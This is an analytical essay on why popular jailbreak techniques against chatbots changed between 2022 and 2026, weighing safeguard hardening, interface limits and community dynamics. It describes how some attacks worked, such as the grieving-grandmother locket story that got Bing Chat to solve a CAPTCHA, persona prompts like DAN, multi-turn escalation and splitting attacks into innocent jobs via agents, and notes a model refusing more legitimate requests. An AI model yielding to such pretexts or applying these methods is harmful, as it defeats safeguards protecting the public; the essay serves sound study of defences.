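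OpenAI built a similar system for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity, and passes relevant ones to a slower reasoning model that can block the reply. On deliberately hard examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Another classifier monitors the internal activity of the two larger models, Sol and Terra, and can pause an answer during a second check.

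For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that one jailbreak is less likely to defeat both. If a jailbreak makes the model comply with a share *p* of forbidden requests, and the classifiers miss a share *q* of the resulting answers, the share that gets through is

*p* × *q*

as long as the failures are independent. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 20%, only 10% would get through. If the jailbreak fools both for the same reason, the result could be as high as 20%. Wrappers from 2022 were designed to fool only a model, which is one reason they do badly against a layered service.

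OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common type of AI processor, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the initial safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, which fell to zero after OpenAI changed the safeguards. This clearly shows hardening against one known attack, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards would resist the next one.

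### What still worked in 2026

If hardening changes which jailbreaks work, fixed disguises should fail more often than adaptive attacks on recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using four types of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Because automatic graders make mistakes, three other models reviewed each apparent success and decided by majority vote whether it was real.

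Both models resisted most attacks. According to *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), a summary of the same work, fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from programs that revised their attack after each reply. These were laboratory attacks, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users were doing, but they show which approach could still get past the defences. A person who steers a conversation also revises the attack after each reply, but makes far fewer attempts.

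*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the tests behind its July ranking, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold between companies. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. People using the less protected models had much less reason to abandon an old technique, so hardening can't have pushed all users in the same direction at the same time.

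Newer models do not improve in every respect. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its programming tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. It became slightly more vulnerable to harmful system instructions and to prefilling, in which a developer writes the first words of the model's answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused severe biology requests slightly less reliably than GPT-5.5 (a safety score of 0.943, down from 0.958), but answered harmless biology questions more readily. OpenAI could rely on its outer filters to catch some of the additional failures.

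GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, brought a larger change in the model itself. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the improvement extends to longer interactions, where escalation should be most effective, and attributes it to new training techniques. OpenAI has also made its safeguards better at using information from several conversations, which could help against attackers who split a job between sessions. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and the 91.5% applies only to hacking.

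### The time needed to find a universal jailbreak

Success rates depend heavily on which attacks a tester chooses. AISI also records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which gives a better idea of how hard an attacker must work. It has found one in every system it has tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

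| System | Subject | Expert time | Conditions |
|---|---|---:|---|
| First of two leading systems, unnamed, from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | A publicly known weakness was enough |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | The tester had to develop a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, tested by July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours | Testers could see the monitor's reasoning and exact policy |

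AISI describes the difference between the first two systems as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to break them. The change in method is as important as the extra time. Anyone who had read about the public weakness might have broken the first system, but breaking the second required an expert who could invent a new method. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

The comparison is weaker evidence of a general trend, because AISI does not say whether one company made both systems. AISI found large differences between recent models from different companies when it tested them on the same subject. Some of the 40-fold increase could therefore reflect differences between companies rather than six months of progress.

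Resistance to jailbreaks also varies widely by subject. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak one model for a subject outside biology than for biology. Companies can monitor the most dangerous biology requests more closely, and fewer people have a harmless reason to make them. In hacking, defenders and attackers ask similar questions, so strict filters are more disruptive.

OpenAI's account of AISI's work on GPT-5.6 fits this pattern. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, including some that worked for long tasks and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones. The short times don't necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 is weaker than the second system in the table, because AISI's testers saw much more of the defences than an ordinary attacker could. That access also helps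 explain why FAR.AI, using publicly documented attacks, failed to find a universal jailbreak for Sol the same month.

The time experts take to find a jailbreak is only an indirect guide to which kinds dominate. After one person has spent seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, others may be able to paste it in seconds. Hardening changes what ordinary users do only if the provider also finds and blocks the jailbreak before many of them copy it.

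### Sexual and rude content

Most of the strongest results concern weapons or hacking, but much community jailbreaking has had other aims, as with Narotica and the single-purpose role-plays on FlowGPT. In Shen and colleagues' collection, the prompts in one of the 11 large clusters, "Toxic", tell the model to swear in every sentence. The cluster's best prompt had a success rate above 99% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and an automated test rated over 22% of the answers to the cluster's prompts as toxic.

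The new classifiers do little to stop such requests. OpenAI's two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6 checks for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it should not block an obscene story. Anthropic lists which kinds of hacking Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to prevent and which they are not. AISI found that even in a protected subject, models answered some forbidden requests without a jailbreak.

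OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that progress against hacking does not automatically carry over to sexual content. The company took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted violations using automatic labels. It predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, with no clear change in most other categories. The increase is small, and OpenAI used a lenient statistical test on several categories at once. The forecast also counts all forbidden sexual replies, whether or not the user tried a jailbreak.

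Supporters of the hardening view can answer that some defences apply to every subject. The safeguard of November 2023 blocked wrappers even when the request was a simple sum, so it would have stopped a DAN user who wanted an obscene joke as well as one who wanted instructions for a weapon. The instruction hierarchy and deliberative alignment can also apply to any rule the provider sets. This answer works well for the copied persona prompts of 2023 but is less convincing for the later changes, because a classifier for biological weapons gives a writer of erotic fiction no reason to try a different method.

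Providers also worry less about a jailbreak that works only once. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working. If each exchange succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that *n* in a row succeed is *s*ⁿ. Even at 90% per exchange, that is about 0.5% for 50 exchanges. Someone who wants a single rude story needs only one success in *k* attempts, which has probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. At 10% per attempt, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. Safeguards that make a cyberattack impractical may therefore only delay someone who is willing to keep regenerating the answer.

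Users who run into a stronger defence can also switch models instead of jailbreak families. Most had not done so in 2023, when about 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were for GPT-3.5, although some users were writing prompts for models such as Pygmalion and Mythalion, which are based on Meta's openly available Llama. AISI notes that people can cheaply remove the trained refusals from such models, and that the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. Someone who leaves a hardened chatbot for one of these models may no longer need a jailbreak, so an old family can decline on the hardened service without a new one replacing it.

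## The view that interfaces and length limits drove the shifts

On the product view, changes to chatbot interfaces and length limits explain much of the history of jailbreaks. People can only enter what an interface accepts, so a company that adds an image button or changes a length limit also changes which jailbreaks are practical, even if its defences stay the same. Until May 2023, for example, the message box in Microsoft's Bing Chat held 2,000 characters, so anyone with a longer persona prompt had to cut it or split it.

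The best argument for this view is that an interface can make an attack impossible, while training only makes it less likely to work. A model trained to resist jailbreaks may refuse a prompt nine times and answer it the tenth, but no number of retries will fit 3,000 characters into a 2,000-character box. Nobody could hide a request in a picture before chatbots accepted pictures, or escalate over ten messages in a service that ended the conversation after five. New products can also make old habits unnecessary. In late 2023 Shen and colleagues noticed users packaging a jailbreak with a model and publishing the pair on a website as a ready-made service, so visitors didn't have to paste the DAN prompt or even know its wording.

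### Prompt length in 2023

Jailbreaks became longer during 2023, which is evidence against the version of the product view in which length limits ended the long persona prompt that year. The average jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' collection had 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as many as an ordinary prompt. The monthly average tended to rise from January onwards, with peaks in June, September and November.

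The large prompt clusters show a similar pattern. All four clusters whose prompts averaged fewer than 500 tokens had stopped growing by 11 October, while six of the seven longer ones kept growing after that date. A tightening limit should have eliminated the longest prompts first. Many of the later jailbreaks were long role-plays from FlowGPT, so the rising average doesn't prove that people were lengthening their DAN prompts. But increasingly strict length limits would have made those role-plays hard to use too.

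Shen and colleagues connect the three peaks to ChatGPT updates in the same months, which brought more capable models with stronger safeguards. On that reading, users wrote longer prompts to get past the safeguards. The match in dates is weak evidence, since OpenAI updated ChatGPT often. The extra text may not have helped much either. Among the prompts they tested, the correlation between length and success was only 0.156, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.257). Shortening a persona prompt might therefore have made it little less effective, and the persona could be kept, as it was in "Simple DAN".

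The collection ends in December 2023, so it cannot rule out a later effect. Testing for one would require collecting jailbreaks in the same way each month from 2024 onwards, sorting them by family and by the service and subscription they were written for, and recording the length limits in force at the time. The claim would be better supported if persona prompts became shorter or disappeared soon after a service lowered its limit, but survived on services that had not lowered theirs.

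### The limits and what they admitted

Bing Chat had the strictest limits of the period. It launched in preview with no cap on conversation length, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* dates the first cap to 17 February 2023. The cap allowed five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gives the reason as very long chats, which could confuse the model, and not jailbreaking.

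Microsoft then raised the cap to 10 turns, then 15, then 20. On 1 June it raised the cap to 30, as Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported. It also doubled the message limit to 4,000 characters in May, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat increases its message character limits from 2,000 to 4,000*. By September it was planning to double that limit again, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft planning to 2x character limit for Bing Chat and BCE* (2023).

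ChatGPT's main constraint was its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its reply. The original GPT-3.5 model had a window of 4,096 tokens, according to a Microsoft developer blog post (2023). GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a window about twice as large (Pike, *32K of Context in Your Pocket*, 2023). *Context Length*, a guide from the London School of Economics, gives the window for ChatGPT Plus subscribers as 32,000 tokens from November 2023, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that size to The Decoder. By mid-2026, OpenAI listed windows for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT from 16,000 tokens on the free plan to 400,000 on the most expensive plan. Developers could use models with windows of more than a million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Compare models*.

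Custom instructions, which are standing preferences that ChatGPT applies to every conversation, had much less room. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported two boxes at launch, each limited to 1,500 characters. The Hey, It Works! blog post *System Prompting In ChatGPT* (April 2025) describes three boxes of the same size. By 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* listed a total limit of 1,500 characters for free users and 5,000 for most paying users.

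The average prompt in the Developer Mode cluster had 934 tokens, or about 3,700 characters at the usual estimate of four characters per token.

| Limit | Size | How much of the prompt fits |
|---|---:|---|
| Bing Chat message, before May 2023 | 2,000 characters | 54% |
| Bing Chat message in Microsoft's Edge browser, from May 2023 | 4,000 characters | All of it, with about 260 characters left for the request |
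| One box of custom instructions, July 2023 | 1,500 characters | 40% |
| Both boxes together, July 2023 | 3,000 characters | 80% |
| Custom instructions on most paid plans, 2026 | 5,000 characters | All of it |
| GPT-3.5's original context window | 4,096 tokens | All of it, taking up 23% of the window |
| ChatGPT Plus context window, from November 2023 | 32,000 tokens | All of it, taking up 3% of the window |

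Some of these limits were tight enough to hinder jailbreaking. A Bing user in March 2023 would have needed two messages to send an average Developer Mode prompt. Under the previous month's five-turn cap, that would have left only three turns for questions. But the average prompt in DAN's cluster, at 426 tokens or about 1,700 characters, would have fitted into even the smallest Bing message with room for a short request. Most jailbreakers weren't using Bing. About nine in ten of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were for GPT-3.5, whose context window had space for either prompt.

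Microsoft also accidentally created something close to an experiment when it brought Bing Chat to Chrome and Safari in late July 2023, limiting messages there to 2,000 characters while Edge allowed 4,000. Windows Latest's *Bing Chat limitations lifted in Chrome and Safari* (2023) reported that this difference ended in October. If length limits determine which family of jailbreak people use, Microsoft's logs for those three months should contain fewer long personas and more short stories from Chrome and Safari than from Edge. The comparison would be imperfect because Chrome and Safari users also had only five messages per conversation and may have differed from Edge users in other ways.

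### How long a pasted prompt lasts

Unlike a message limit, a context window lets in the whole jailbreak prompt, but the conversation eventually pushes it out. In the LSE guide's example, a model can handle 2,000 words and a chat has reached 2,100. The first 100 words, which may have contained the user's main instructions, are no longer available to the model. ChatGPT usually drops old text without warning, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, a guide from a company that sells a ChatGPT add-on.

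If the window holds *W* tokens, the jailbreak takes up *P* and each exchange adds *e*, the jailbreak stays complete for about

(*W* − *P*) / *e*

exchanges. With exchanges of 300 tokens, a 934-token prompt would last about ten exchanges in GPT-3.5's original window and about 100 in the 32,000-token window of ChatGPT Plus. Prompts that asked for two answers to every question would have used up the space faster.

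In *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*, Pike observed that models with small context windows can lose their opening instructions in a long conversation and stop following them. Some of the lapses that DAN users blamed on patches may have had this cause. But a small context window can't explain the refusals users saw in ChatGPT's first reply, when the whole prompt was still in the window.

Larger context windows and looser turn caps may also have made the longest escalation attacks easier, but they don't explain why escalation became prominent in 2024. Mindgard's tester flattered Claude over 25 turns, which would have exceeded every cap that Bing set before June 2023. Kevin Zwaan argued with Claude for hours, which would have been less useful if his earlier arguments had kept dropping out of the context window. But most Crescendo conversations took fewer than five turns and the longest took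 ten, so at 300 tokens per turn they would have fitted into the GPT-3.5 window of 2022. Bing already allowed 30 turns ten months before Microsoft described Crescendo.

### Custom instructions, custom GPTs and memory

OpenAI began offering custom instructions to paying users on 20 July 2023. A persona saved there would apply to every new chat without being pasted in again. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) explains that its moderation system was meant to help stop people from saving instructions that broke its rules, and that the model could ignore any that got through. OpenAI evidently anticipated misuse, but these precautions don't show how many people tried to save jailbreak personas.

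On the day Custom Instructions launched, a developer known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal how it handled the saved text. Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* (2023) reproduces part of the result. Extracting this hidden text was not a jailbreak, but it showed that the user's words went into the same block of system instructions as OpenAI's own, which could help a jailbreaker. The user's words were labeled as user-provided, so a forged policy saved there would not automatically have carried OpenAI's authority. It might still have fooled a model that judges authority by style, a tendency Ye and colleagues found.

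Custom GPTs followed in November 2023, and Pliny's "Godmode" is a clear case of a jailbreak moving into one. The people who used it in May 2024 never handled its text, so the prompt's length no longer mattered to them. Users had been packaging jailbreaks with models on other websites before custom GPTs existed, so OpenAI's feature extended an existing practice.

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI started testing memory, which lets ChatGPT carry details from one conversation to another. Liam Fedus, a research scientist at the company, told Fortune (2024) that memory would hold a couple of thousand tokens, which is more than an average Developer Mode prompt needs. But ChatGPT kept relevant details from conversations, so it might summarize a jailbreak and lose the exact wording that made it work. For explicit instructions, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* recommended the custom instructions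 field instead of memory.

By mid-2026, ChatGPT's memory had expanded to draw on past chats, stored files and connected services such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Text could therefore influence a conversation without the user typing it there. If an attack came from text in a stranger's email, it would be prompt injection rather than a jailbreak by the user.

### The keepsake in Bing Chat

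The clearest example of an old trick in a new medium dates from October 2023, when Denis Shiryaev gave Bing Chat an ordinary CAPTCHA image and asked what the text was. Bing Chat identified the puzzle and refused, explaining that such tests exist to tell people from machines. Shiryaev then pasted the same puzzle onto a photograph of hands holding an open locket. He wrote that the locket had belonged to his late grandmother and that the text was a private code between them. Bing Chat replied with condolences and the text of the CAPTCHA, according to Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* (2023).

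Neowin (2023) dates his post on X to 1 October, and IBTimes UK's *Bing Chat Can Be Tricked Into Solving CAPTCHAs, Here's How* adds that he also shared it on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. In *Social Engineering Chatbots With Sad-Sob Stories, For Fun And Profit*, Hackaday wanted to see someone replicate the result before drawing conclusions, which was sensible after a single success.

Shiryaev changed both the picture and the story between his attempts. The locket may have made the puzzle look less like a CAPTCHA, in which case the trick depended on image input. Or the grieving message may have been the main reason the trick worked, as in the original grandma exploit. Testing the locket with a neutral question and the plain CAPTCHA with the sad story, several times each, would separate the two effects. Shiryaev called his method a kind of visual prompting, which suggests he thought the picture mattered.

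Whichever explanation is right, image input was also necessary in another sense, because nobody could ask a text-only chatbot to read a CAPTCHA. The feature created a new kind of request to refuse, and a user soon made that request using a story that was already six months old. Length limits did not force his choice, because his message had fewer than 300 characters and a much longer one would have fitted.

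### Voice, visible reasoning and agents

ChatGPT gained voice conversations in September 2023, at about the same time as image input. Voice should discourage long templates more than any character limit does. An average Developer Mode prompt is about 700 words, which would take four to five minutes to read aloud, and a speaker can't easily reproduce labelled fields or brackets. A short story or a gradual conversation suits speech much better. This is a prediction from the feature's design, and testing it would require comparing spoken and typed jailbreaks from the same service.

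Reasoning models let users see some or all of the model's reasoning, but didn't change what users could enter. OpenAI's o1 showed a summary of its reasoning from September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 showed its reasoning in full from January 2025. Seeing Claude's reasoning may have helped Mindgard's tester in the conversation about explosives, although Mindgard doesn't show that the tester would have failed without seeing it.

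The product view is stronger for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and by that September the hackers Anthropic calls GTG-1002 were using Claude Code to split attacks into innocent-looking jobs. Someone could do the same in an ordinary chat window, but they would have to copy every result into the next conversation by hand. Software that hands jobs to many copies of Claude makes the method practical on a large scale. The hackers also used a false identity, but this didn't depend on the interface, since other hackers used much the same pretext when they asked Gemini for advice.

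### An old family in a new field

The obvious objection is that using a jailbreak in a new place does not make it a new kind of jailbreak. DAN would still be a persona prompt if someone typed it into the custom instructions box, Godmode was one of Pliny's jailbreaks repackaged, and the grandmother prompt used the same device in Bing Chat as in Clyde.

The objection is right for those three examples, but supporters of the product view can still argue that a new interface changes how common each existing family of jailbreaks is. Suppose the library replaces its chat window with a telephone line. Readers could no longer paste a settings file but could still tell bedtime stories, so fiction would make up a larger share of jailbreaks even though nobody had invented a new technique. An interface can also make a technique useful for the first time. Agents helped task splitting far more than they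 helped personas.

On this narrower reading, the product view needs evidence that the balance among kinds of jailbreak changed after a launch. The cases above can't provide it, because each records one user or group succeeding in a new place, with no count of what everyone else was doing before and after.

Moving a jailbreak from the chat into the settings can also distort the counts. A persona saved in custom instructions works in every later chat, but the user types it only once, in a field that a log of messages may not record. The WildChat researchers ran their own service, so they could not have seen what people saved in ChatGPT's settings. If many persona users had moved their prompts there after July 2023, pasted personas would have become rarer in chat logs even if just as many people were still using personas.

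## The view that communities and publicity drove the shifts

On the social view, the dominant kind of jailbreak depends mainly on who is jailbreaking, what they want and where they can share it. Publicity matters because it both spreads a prompt and brings it to the provider's attention. A kind of jailbreak can also disappear from the records because its users have moved elsewhere.

Hobbyists who enjoy testing a chatbot want a prompt that unlocks many answers and that others can try. Someone who wants an erotic story needs only a prompt that produces it, while a paid tester needs whatever gets past the client's defences. If one of these groups grows or moves, the most common kind of jailbreak can change even if nobody changes their methods.

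### Amateurs and regulars

In Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreaks shared in 2023, 79% of the 803 accounts that posted one did so only once. Only 28 accounts (3.5%) kept posting for more than 100 days, but they averaged nine jailbreaks each and contributed roughly 250 in total, or 18% of the collection. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from targeting GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

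There were so few regulars that if one got bored, a family of jailbreaks could develop noticeably more slowly. The amateurs mattered too, because they tested prompts that others had posted. Shen and colleagues found that the comments under jailbreak posts were often about whether the prompt worked.

Alex Albert's site, Jailbreak Chat, made this testing more formal by letting visitors vote on how well each prompt worked. Albert also had a newsletter that, by his count, had several thousand followers. He told Metz that getting a forbidden answer was like unlocking the next level of a video game. Some uses were harmless. Albert used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Hemingway, and Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament. A general-purpose persona such as DAN suited people like this, who wanted to see what else the chatbot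 would say.

### From forums to FlowGPT

From December 2022 to August 2023, Discord and Reddit supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Before then, a new cluster usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. In the autumn more clusters began to appear on the websites, and Shen and colleagues thought the older communities were by then mostly promoting them.

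The December figure probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers stopped collecting from Reddit at the end of November. But the websites were already ahead in September.

This move matters for the history of techniques because the Exception and Narrative clusters, the last two large ones to emerge, appeared only on FlowGPT. Suppose that websites supply a share *w* of all jailbreaks, and that persona prompts make up a share *a* of the jailbreaks on websites and *b* of those on forums. The overall share of persona prompts is

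*w* · *a* + (1 − *w*) · *b*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that persona prompts always make up 20% of the jailbreaks on websites and 60% of those on forums. If the websites' share of all jailbreaks rises from 20% to 75%, the overall share of persona prompts falls from 52% to 30%. Anyone looking only at the total would conclude that users were giving up personas, even though forum users were writing them as often as before and different people had started posting on the websites.

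The real values of *a* and *b* are unknown, because Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by wording instead of by family. But something similar probably happened in late 2023, because the people writing single-purpose role-plays on FlowGPT had little need for universal prompts like those hobbyists traded on Reddit.

### Keeping prompts off public sites

The "Anarchy" cluster, whose prompts push a chatbot towards unethical answers, first appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023. It took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Its last new prompt dates from 9 September, 159 days after the first, so someone who followed only Reddit would have missed nearly all of that period.

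Shen and colleagues read the comments on Discord to find out why the prompts spread so slowly. Some users had asked others not to post them on public platforms, to avoid detection. These users evidently believed that publicity got jailbreaks blocked. Pliny's Godmode was removed quickly in 2024 after it spread on X and reached the news, which suggests they had a point. Two Discord prompts from small clusters also survived OpenAI's safeguard of November 2023, which suggests the same, although two prompts are too few to prove anything.

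Secrecy also distorts the dates in any history based on public posts. A jailbreak may first appear on Reddit months after people began using it. Even the Discord servers in the collection were fairly easy to find, since the researchers chose them from the 20 largest results of a search for "ChatGPT" in a public directory. Smaller groups may have kept their prompts secret for longer.

### What ordinary users say

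Only a small share of the people who try jailbreaks post them. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed regular chatbot users in Britain in June and July 2024. They began with 3,270 adults from Prolific, a paid survey panel, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They invited the about 36% who used a chatbot at least once a week to the main survey, and kept 906 after removing those who failed a quality check, answered too quickly or turned out not to use chatbots.

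The survey questions did not use the word "jailbreak", since people may do it without calling it that. The survey first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. It then asked people who said yes whether they had ever "tried to make [their conversational agent] output something it intentionally refused to at first".

| Answer | People |
|---|---:|
| The chatbot had never refused | 483 |
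| It had refused once | 186 |
| It had refused more than once | 165 |
| Had tried once to get past a refusal | 114 |
| Had tried more than once | 117 |

Grosse and Ebert report that 28% of their sample had jailbroken a chatbot, which is 231 of the 834 people who answered the first question, or about 25% of all 906. Only 351 people remembered a refusal, so roughly two-thirds of them tried to get round it.

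People who had tried jailbreaking gave three main reasons about equally often: exploring what the chatbot could do (129 people), fun (121) and getting particular information (120). They could choose more than one reason. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried jailbreaking, and those who had tried it tended to rate their skill with chatbots more highly. But when the researchers considered these characteristics together, none reliably predicted who would try it.

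The survey counts any attempt, successful or not, so someone who once politely rephrased a question counts the same as a regular user of DAN. Respondents also weren't asked what they typed, so the survey can't show which family of jailbreak was most common. But it does show how unrepresentative posted prompts are. If the sample is typical, about one UK adult in eleven had tried to get past a refusal by mid-2024, whereas Shen and colleagues found only 803 accounts posting jailbreaks in a year of data from popular sites around the world. A shift in what those few hundred people posted need not reflect a change in what everyone else was doing.

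### The Reddit ban

On 18 December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the best-known public forum for sharing jailbreaks. It had grown from 13,500 members in Shen and colleagues' study to more than 229,000, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. In the notice that replaced the forum, Reddit cited a breach of Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, but did not explain what the members had done. One user on X complained that Reddit had given no warning.

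Within hours of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no figures, and it was too early to know where most members would settle. The site also reported that X would forbid jailbreaking in its terms of service from 15 January 2026. It described signs of a coordinated effort by the platforms but cited no evidence that the companies had consulted each other.

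The ban came too late to explain the attention that policy-like formats and multi-turn escalation received in 2024 and 2025, but it does affect comparisons with later years. A count based on Reddit would show a collapse after December 2025 even if people went on jailbreaking as much as ever, and researchers would find it harder to follow people who moved to Discord. Journalists would also come across fewer pasted templates. This may partly explain why Hart thought in May 2026 that attacks had become more conversational, though the conversational attacks he described were real.

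### Paid testing and withheld prompts

By 2026 some people were jailbreaking chatbots for a living. The Greek newspaper To Vima, drawing on The Guardian's interviews that spring, describes a competitive field of freelancers and specialist companies. One interviewee, Valen Tagliabue, spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to explore Claude's limits. Hobbyists were still active. David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San José, California, runs a group of nearly 9,000 jailbreakers who share and discuss techniques, and calls his own jailbreaking a constant obsession.

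AI companies had helped bring about this change. Metz reported in April 2023 that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had recently shared one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and written that the company was considering a bounty programme. Some large AI companies later helped fund HackAPrompt, a contest in which about 30,000 people tried to break AI models within a year. Tagliabue won it. Anthropic's bug bounty supplied more than half of the 28 expert jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues studied.

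Professional testers look for different things than hobbyists do. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes the work of his team at the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested models for most of the leading developers. The team looks for universal jailbreaks that keep producing accurate, harmful information through the many exchanges that serious misuse would require, rather than ones that get a model to write something toxic once. That can justify hours of work on ciphers or automated searches. As more of the known jailbreaks come from testers, the typical one will look more technical, whatever ordinary users are doing.

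Paid work also gives people a reason to keep their prompts private. A hobbyist gains nothing from a prompt that nobody sees, but a paid tester may report one to the company and never post it. Such a prompt becomes public only if someone writes about it, as Zhu and colleagues did.

Disclosing a jailbreak could have much more serious consequences from June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that the shutdown came three days after the models' launch and calls the jailbreak behind it disputed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that no tester had yet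 found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to release it. The claim is unverified because outsiders haven't seen the prompt. Withholding a jailbreak was a sharp change from May 2024, when Pliny posted one for GPT-4o within about four hours of the model's release. The June order may have influenced the decision, because publishing a powerful prompt could now cause everyone, including the jailbreaker, to lose access to the model.

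Anyone who heard about DAN in 2023 could paste it into ChatGPT the same day, but people who heard about Pliny's claim had no prompt to copy. If other prominent jailbreakers also withhold their prompts, the publicity a jailbreak gets will become an even less reliable guide to how many people use it.

### Leaving for uncensored models

Some people stop jailbreaking because they have switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, with the trained refusals removed. Even unmodified, some open-weight models refused very little. Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, a 2023 model from Databricks, answered 86% of their forbidden questions without a jailbreak, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5. Open-weight models are also about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies.

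The number of people who have switched to uncensored models is unknown. Those who wanted erotic fiction had an obvious reason to switch, because a less capable model can still write an acceptable story, whereas a security tester hired to examine Claude has to use Claude. Suppose a chatbot has 60 users who write forbidden fiction and 40 testers who use technical templates. If 40 of the fiction writers leave for an uncensored model, the testers' share of users rises from 40% to 67%, even though the testers' behavior hasn't changed.

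An "uncensored" service may still depend on a jailbreak that its customers never see. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that advertises to criminals and promises to answer anything. Researchers at ThreatDown found that it was reselling access to a jailbroken version of Grok. Only the seller needs a working jailbreak, so a study of what users type could miss the technique completely.

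### Whether communities only follow what works

Supporters of the hardening view can reply that all these people choose jailbreaks that work, so providers' defences are the deeper cause. Visitors to Jailbreak Chat voted on effectiveness. Shen and colleagues suggest that once a prompt proves effective, people spread it to other platforms and write variants of it, while prompts that don't spread usually disappear soon after they are created. They also tentatively attribute the end of DAN's cluster to patching. Riedl predicted in 2023 that jailbreaking would be "sort of a race", with some jailbreaks failing as models improved and new ones replacing them. Keeping prompts secret on Discord also makes sense only if providers fix the ones they discover.

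This is a good objection to any version of the social view that treats fashion as a sufficient explanation. A famous prompt that no longer works will soon lose its users, however much they like it. But many jailbreaks may work at the same time, and effectiveness alone doesn't determine which ones people copy. In the spring of 2023, 37 of the 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested from the large clusters would have succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5, so users had many to choose from. The researchers also found that the newest clusters were not necessarily the most effective.

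FlowGPT is even more difficult to explain on the hardening view. Exception and Narrative became large clusters there but never appeared on the forums, although most FlowGPT jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, which people on Reddit and Discord were also trying to break. If defences alone determined the choice of technique, people should have used similar prompts against the same model wherever they posted them. Differences in what the two groups wanted explain this better than differences in the defences they faced.

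Whether a jailbreak works also depends on what its writer wanted it for. The prompt that had the chatbot play a character existing only for sexual role-play failed in Shen and colleagues' test because the character refused to write campaign emails. The prompt's writer may still have been happy with it.

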